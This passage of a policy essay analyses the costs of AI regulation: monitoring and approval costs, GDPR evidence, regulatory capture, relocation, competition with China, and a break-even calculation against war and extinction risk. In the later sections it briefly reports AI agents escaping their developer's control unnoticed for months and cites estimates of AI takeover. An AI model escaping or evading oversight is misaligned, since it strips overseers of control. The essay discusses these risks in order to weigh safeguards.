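Carrying out safety measures can cost much more than documenting them. OpenAI's new monitoring, for instance, uses so much computing that it could easily cost the company hundreds of millions of dollars a year. But no law required OpenAI to adopt it, so a legal duty to monitor would add this cost only for developers that would not otherwise monitor their models.

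### Waiting

A developer that must wait for approval loses revenue, and its customers lose the use of the model in the meantime. OpenAI took in about $2.2 billion a month in the second quarter of 2026. If a month's wait cost it a tenth of that month's revenue, the loss would be over $200 million, more than a hundred times what The Future Society expected compliance to cost. Tests that run alongside training cause less delay, so when a check takes place may matter more than what it costs.

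Europeans already wait longer for some products. Meta launched its social network Threads in the EU five months after the United States, and Apple's AI features reached European iPhones about five months late. Both companies blamed EU rules, though mainly those on competition. Delaying a cure would do much more harm than delaying a social network. A rule limited to the most capable general-purpose models would not cover narrower medical programs. But if Amodei is right that AI could soon cure most major diseases, many of the cures may depend on the models that the rule does cover.

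### Evidence from privacy law

Economists have studied the effects of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that took effect in May 2018. Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, followed 4.1 million apps in Google's store from 2016 to 2019. They found that the law drove out about a third of the available apps and halved the entry of new ones. Using a model of the market, they estimated that consumers' benefit from apps would fall by about a third in the long run, not counting any gain in privacy.

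NBER's *Impacts of the European Union’s Data Protection Regulations*, a summary of the same research, reports that the number of new apps that became successful also fell by more than 40%, which suggests that the law did more than clear out apps nobody wanted. The summary also reports that the law made European apps less intrusive, as intended.

Investment seems to have fallen too. In a 2018 working paper, the economists Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman compared young technology companies in Europe and the United States. After the GDPR took effect, the European companies made about 18% fewer deals with investors each week than the comparison predicted, and raised about 40% less per deal on average. The study covered only the first months, and a boom in American investment would also produce this gap.

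This evidence applies best to the AI Act's duties on high-risk uses, which can fall on many small suppliers. Even there, it probably overstates the damage, because the GDPR covered almost every app that handled personal data, while the Commission expected 5% to 15% of AI systems to be high-risk. The GDPR also made it harder to earn money from targeted advertising, whereas a duty to test a model doesn't restrict how its developer makes money from it.

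The evidence applies poorly to frontier models. A hobbyist whose app earns €500 a year will withdraw it rather than hire a lawyer, but a company that has invested €2 billion in a model will not abandon it over a cost of €1.4 million. The GDPR is also weak evidence about the effects of licences or pauses, since it generally let companies launch products without prior approval.

### The advantage to large firms

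A fixed cost is a heavier burden for a small company than for a large one. The Future Society estimates that the relative burden is about 19 times as heavy for a model trained with 10²⁴ operations as for one trained with 10²⁶. The problem is worse outside the frontier, where the average small or medium-sized European company adds about €174,000 of value a year, less than the lowest estimate for setting up a quality management system.

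The GDPR had this effect among the companies that supply websites with advertising and other services. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found that websites used 15% fewer outside suppliers shortly after the law took effect. Websites were more likely to drop small suppliers, and the market became 17% more concentrated. The number of suppliers that websites used recovered within the year, but Google had gained ground on its rivals.

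Legislators can largely avoid this by exempting small firms, as California did with its revenue threshold. When a large company asks for such a law, that is some evidence of good faith, because its smaller rivals will not share the burden.

A more serious danger is *regulatory capture*, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation and shape it for their own benefit, for instance to keep out competitors. When Altman asked the US Senate in May 2023 for an agency to license the most capable models, critics suspected that he wanted this kind of advantage. Capture can also make rules too weak. Time magazine reported in 2023 that OpenAI had lobbied EU officials in 2022 not to treat its general-purpose systems as high-risk in themselves.

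The danger of regulatory capture depends on the regulator's powers. An established company has much to gain from influencing who gets a licence, because refusing one can shut out a rival altogether. It has much less to gain from a duty to report accidents, though it may still lobby for a narrow definition of an accident.

### Would companies leave?

Musk answered the threat that AI companies would move to China by pointing out that Boeing had not moved there despite strict regulation. This is a good answer where a rule applies to the product. An American airline needs a certified aircraft wherever it is built, so Boeing could not escape the rule by leaving. Boeing did open a plant in Zhoushan in 2018 to finish aircraft for Chinese airlines, but it did so to win customers rather than to avoid regulation.

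The AI Act also applies to anyone who sells AI in the EU, wherever they developed it, and large companies do not readily give up a market of 450 million people. In May 2023 Altman said that OpenAI might leave the EU if it could not comply with the Act, but two days later he said it had no plans to leave.

Musk's reply is much weaker against rules on development. A company can train a model in one country and sell access to it in another, so requiring a licence for training runs would give it a reason to build its next data centre abroad. China is an unlikely choice because the United States restricts exports of the best chips to China, which also has AI rules of its own. The Gulf states are more plausible, and in 2025 OpenAI announced a large data centre in Abu Dhabi.

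Companies sometimes carry out threats to move. Musk moved Tesla's headquarters from California to Texas in 2021, and in 2024 he said SpaceX and X would follow, partly in protest at a California law about schools. But Tesla kept its California factory and still sells cars in the state. A government that regulates AI development can make moving less attractive by applying the same rules to models that are trained abroad but sold in its own market.

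### Competition with China

Someone who accepts that AI could end civilisation can still oppose American rules because of China. Suppose the rules delay American developers by a year and Chinese developers are less than a year behind. The most capable models would then come from companies that American officials cannot inspect, and the United States would have weaker AI for defending itself against hacking and propaganda. The rules would have increased the risk they were meant to reduce if Chinese developers were less careful than American ones, and if both were equally careful, the United States would have given up its lead without reducing the risk.

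The strength of this argument depends on how much a rule slows developers down. Suppose the computing used to train leading models quadruples every year, roughly the pace of recent years, and monitoring adds 20% to the computing a developer needs. If its computing budget stayed the same, the developer would fall behind by ln 1.2 ÷ ln 4, or about 0.13 years, just over a month and a half. A developer with a six-month lead would still be ahead after that delay, but not after a year-long pause.

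A long pause would therefore need an agreement with China that each side could verify. Large training runs would be fairly easy to find, because they need tens of thousands of specialised chips, which few companies can make, and buildings that use as much electricity as a city. Inspections also have a precedent, since American and Soviet officials visited each other's missile sites under a 1987 treaty. But AI inspectors would have to check what the chips were computing without learning commercial or military secrets, and developers keep finding ways to reach a given ability with less computing. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but they included no way to verify compliance.

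China's existing rules weaken the claim that any American rule would favour an unregulated rival. They show that the Chinese government will accept some commercial cost to keep AI under political control, although they do not cover unreleased research and so would not slow a secret race to superintelligence. A system that nobody could control would threaten the government's political control, so it has its own reason to want limits.

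### A break-even calculation

We can't add up these costs with any confidence, but we can work out how much good the rules would have to do to justify a given price. Suppose they cost $100 billion a year, several times even the Center for Data Innovation's estimate, and we value each life at $1 million, which is low compared with the more than $13 million used by the US Department of Transportation.

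If each life is valued at $1 million, the loss of 8 billion lives would cost $8,000 trillion. Rules that cost $100 billion a year would then be justified if they cut the yearly probability of extinction by 1 in 80,000 ($100 billion ÷ $8,000 trillion). A war that killed one million people would cost $1 trillion, so the same rules would have to cut its yearly probability by 1 in 10, or 10 percentage points.

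| Yearly cost of the rules | War that kills 1 million | War and famine that kill 2 billion | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| **$1 billion** | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 2 million | 1 in 8 million |
| **$100 billion** | 1 in 10 | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 80,000 |
| **$1 trillion** | From certain to zero | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 8,000 |

Rules cannot remove more risk than exists, so rules that cost $100 billion a year could pay for themselves by preventing the smaller war only if AI would otherwise start such a war at least once every ten years. No AI fake is known to have started a war, so this danger alone does not justify that cost.

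The result is very different for extinction. If we treat the 5% median from the 2023 survey as a risk of extinction and spread it over 50 years, the risk is about 0.1% a year, and the rules would need to remove only about 1.2% of it to justify their cost. But if LeCun is right that the risk is below 0.01%, the annual risk is less than 1 in 500,000, and even perfect rules would be worth no more than $16 billion a year.

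Whether AI could cause extinction affects this calculation more than compliance costs do, so people who argue only about those costs are mostly arguing about the wrong number. Replacing the smaller war with extinction makes the required reduction 8,000 times smaller, whereas the dispute between the Center for Data Innovation and the Commission changes the price by a factor of about 50 at most.

### Where the calculation fails

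Nobody knows how much any rule would reduce the risk of extinction. Detecting a change of 1 in 80,000 would take tens of thousands of years of records. Regulators can measure smaller things, such as how long developers take to notice that their agents have escaped. OpenAI took more than two months, and a rule that cut this to a day would almost certainly help, but any estimate of how much it would lower the probability of extinction would still be a guess.

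The rules might also increase the risk by driving development to less careful companies or countries. Suppose they cut the yearly risk by 10 in 80,000 if developers stay and raise it by the same amount if developers leave. If the rules cost $100 billion a year, they are worth having only if the chance that developers stay is above 55%. Even if they cost nothing, that chance would have to be above 50%. Whether the rules lower or raise the risk therefore matters more than how much they cost, which is a good reason to prefer rules that apply to a product wherever its developer is based.

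The cost of regulation should include deaths caused by delay, even though nobody could name the victims. If AI would soon save a million lives a year, a rule that held this up by a month would lead to about 83,000 deaths. Valued in the same way, those lives add $83 billion to the cost of the rules, nearly doubling it. A supporter of regulation can reply that most rules need not delay medicine, which is true of a duty to report accidents but not of a general pause.

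The last problem is that a vast loss can justify almost any measure to prevent it, even when the loss is very unlikely. On these figures, preventing a one-in-a-million yearly chance of extinction is worth $8 billion a year, and anyone can invent such a danger. An opponent of regulation could imagine that the rules will delay a defence against some future plague, and demand that as much be spent on repealing them. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after a story in which an unarmed mugger persuades the philosopher Blaise Pascal to hand over his wallet by promising an enormous reward that the mugger almost certainly cannot deliver.

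Some philosophers, such as Bradley Monton, would ignore probabilities below a certain cut-off. This avoids Pascal's mugging, but any cut-off is arbitrary, and somebody could make a serious danger disappear by dividing it into so many scenarios that the probability of each falls below it.

Many researchers do not think the danger from AI is tiny, and a rule needs to reduce it only slightly to be worthwhile. People often take precautions that will probably make no difference, such as wearing a seat belt on a short drive. But we have crash statistics for seat belts, and only a few partial warnings for AI, such as the Hugging Face incident. It seems reasonable to ask for a plausible mechanism, and for evidence that some of its steps have happened, before giving so much weight to the size of the loss. AI meets that standard better than most imagined catastrophes. Someone who shares LeCun's estimate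 can still reasonably object that the whole risk is tiny, and the calculation gives that person little reason to pay for expensive rules.

### Reports, licences and pauses

Reporting duties avoid most of these difficulties. They delay no cures, give companies little reason to move, and would barely affect a race with China. Even if they cost $1 billion a year, more than the European Commission's estimate for all high-risk AI in the EU, they would be worth it if they reduced the yearly chance of a million-death war by 1 in 1,000. A legislator could therefore support them without believing that AI threatens civilisation. Staffing would not cost much either. The Commission estimated that the extra supervision it proposed for the AI Office in 2025, along with a new testing scheme, would need 53 staff.

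Reports would also supply some of the facts missing from the calculation, such as how often agents escape and which safeguards fail. But reports alone don't prevent harm, and companies may support a reporting law in the hope that legislators will consider the problem solved.

Licensing can stop a dangerous model, but it has all five costs. They would be lowest if the regulator licensed only a few models a year, tested them during training and had a deadline for each decision. The case for licensing would be much stronger if incident reports showed that some developers were running tests or releasing models that others considered too dangerous.

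A pause would cost far more. If AI would otherwise save a million lives a year, a one-year pause would cost $1 trillion in lives alone, and would have to cut the risk of extinction by at least 1 in 8,000 to be worth it. It could do this only if rivals also paused and researchers used the time to make AI safer. Christiano puts the chance of an AI takeover in the next year at around 10%. If a takeover meant extinction, and a pause cut that chance by even one percentage point, the pause would be worth 80 times its cost. On LeCun's estimate, a pause that removed all of a year's risk would be worth less than a sixtieth of its cost.
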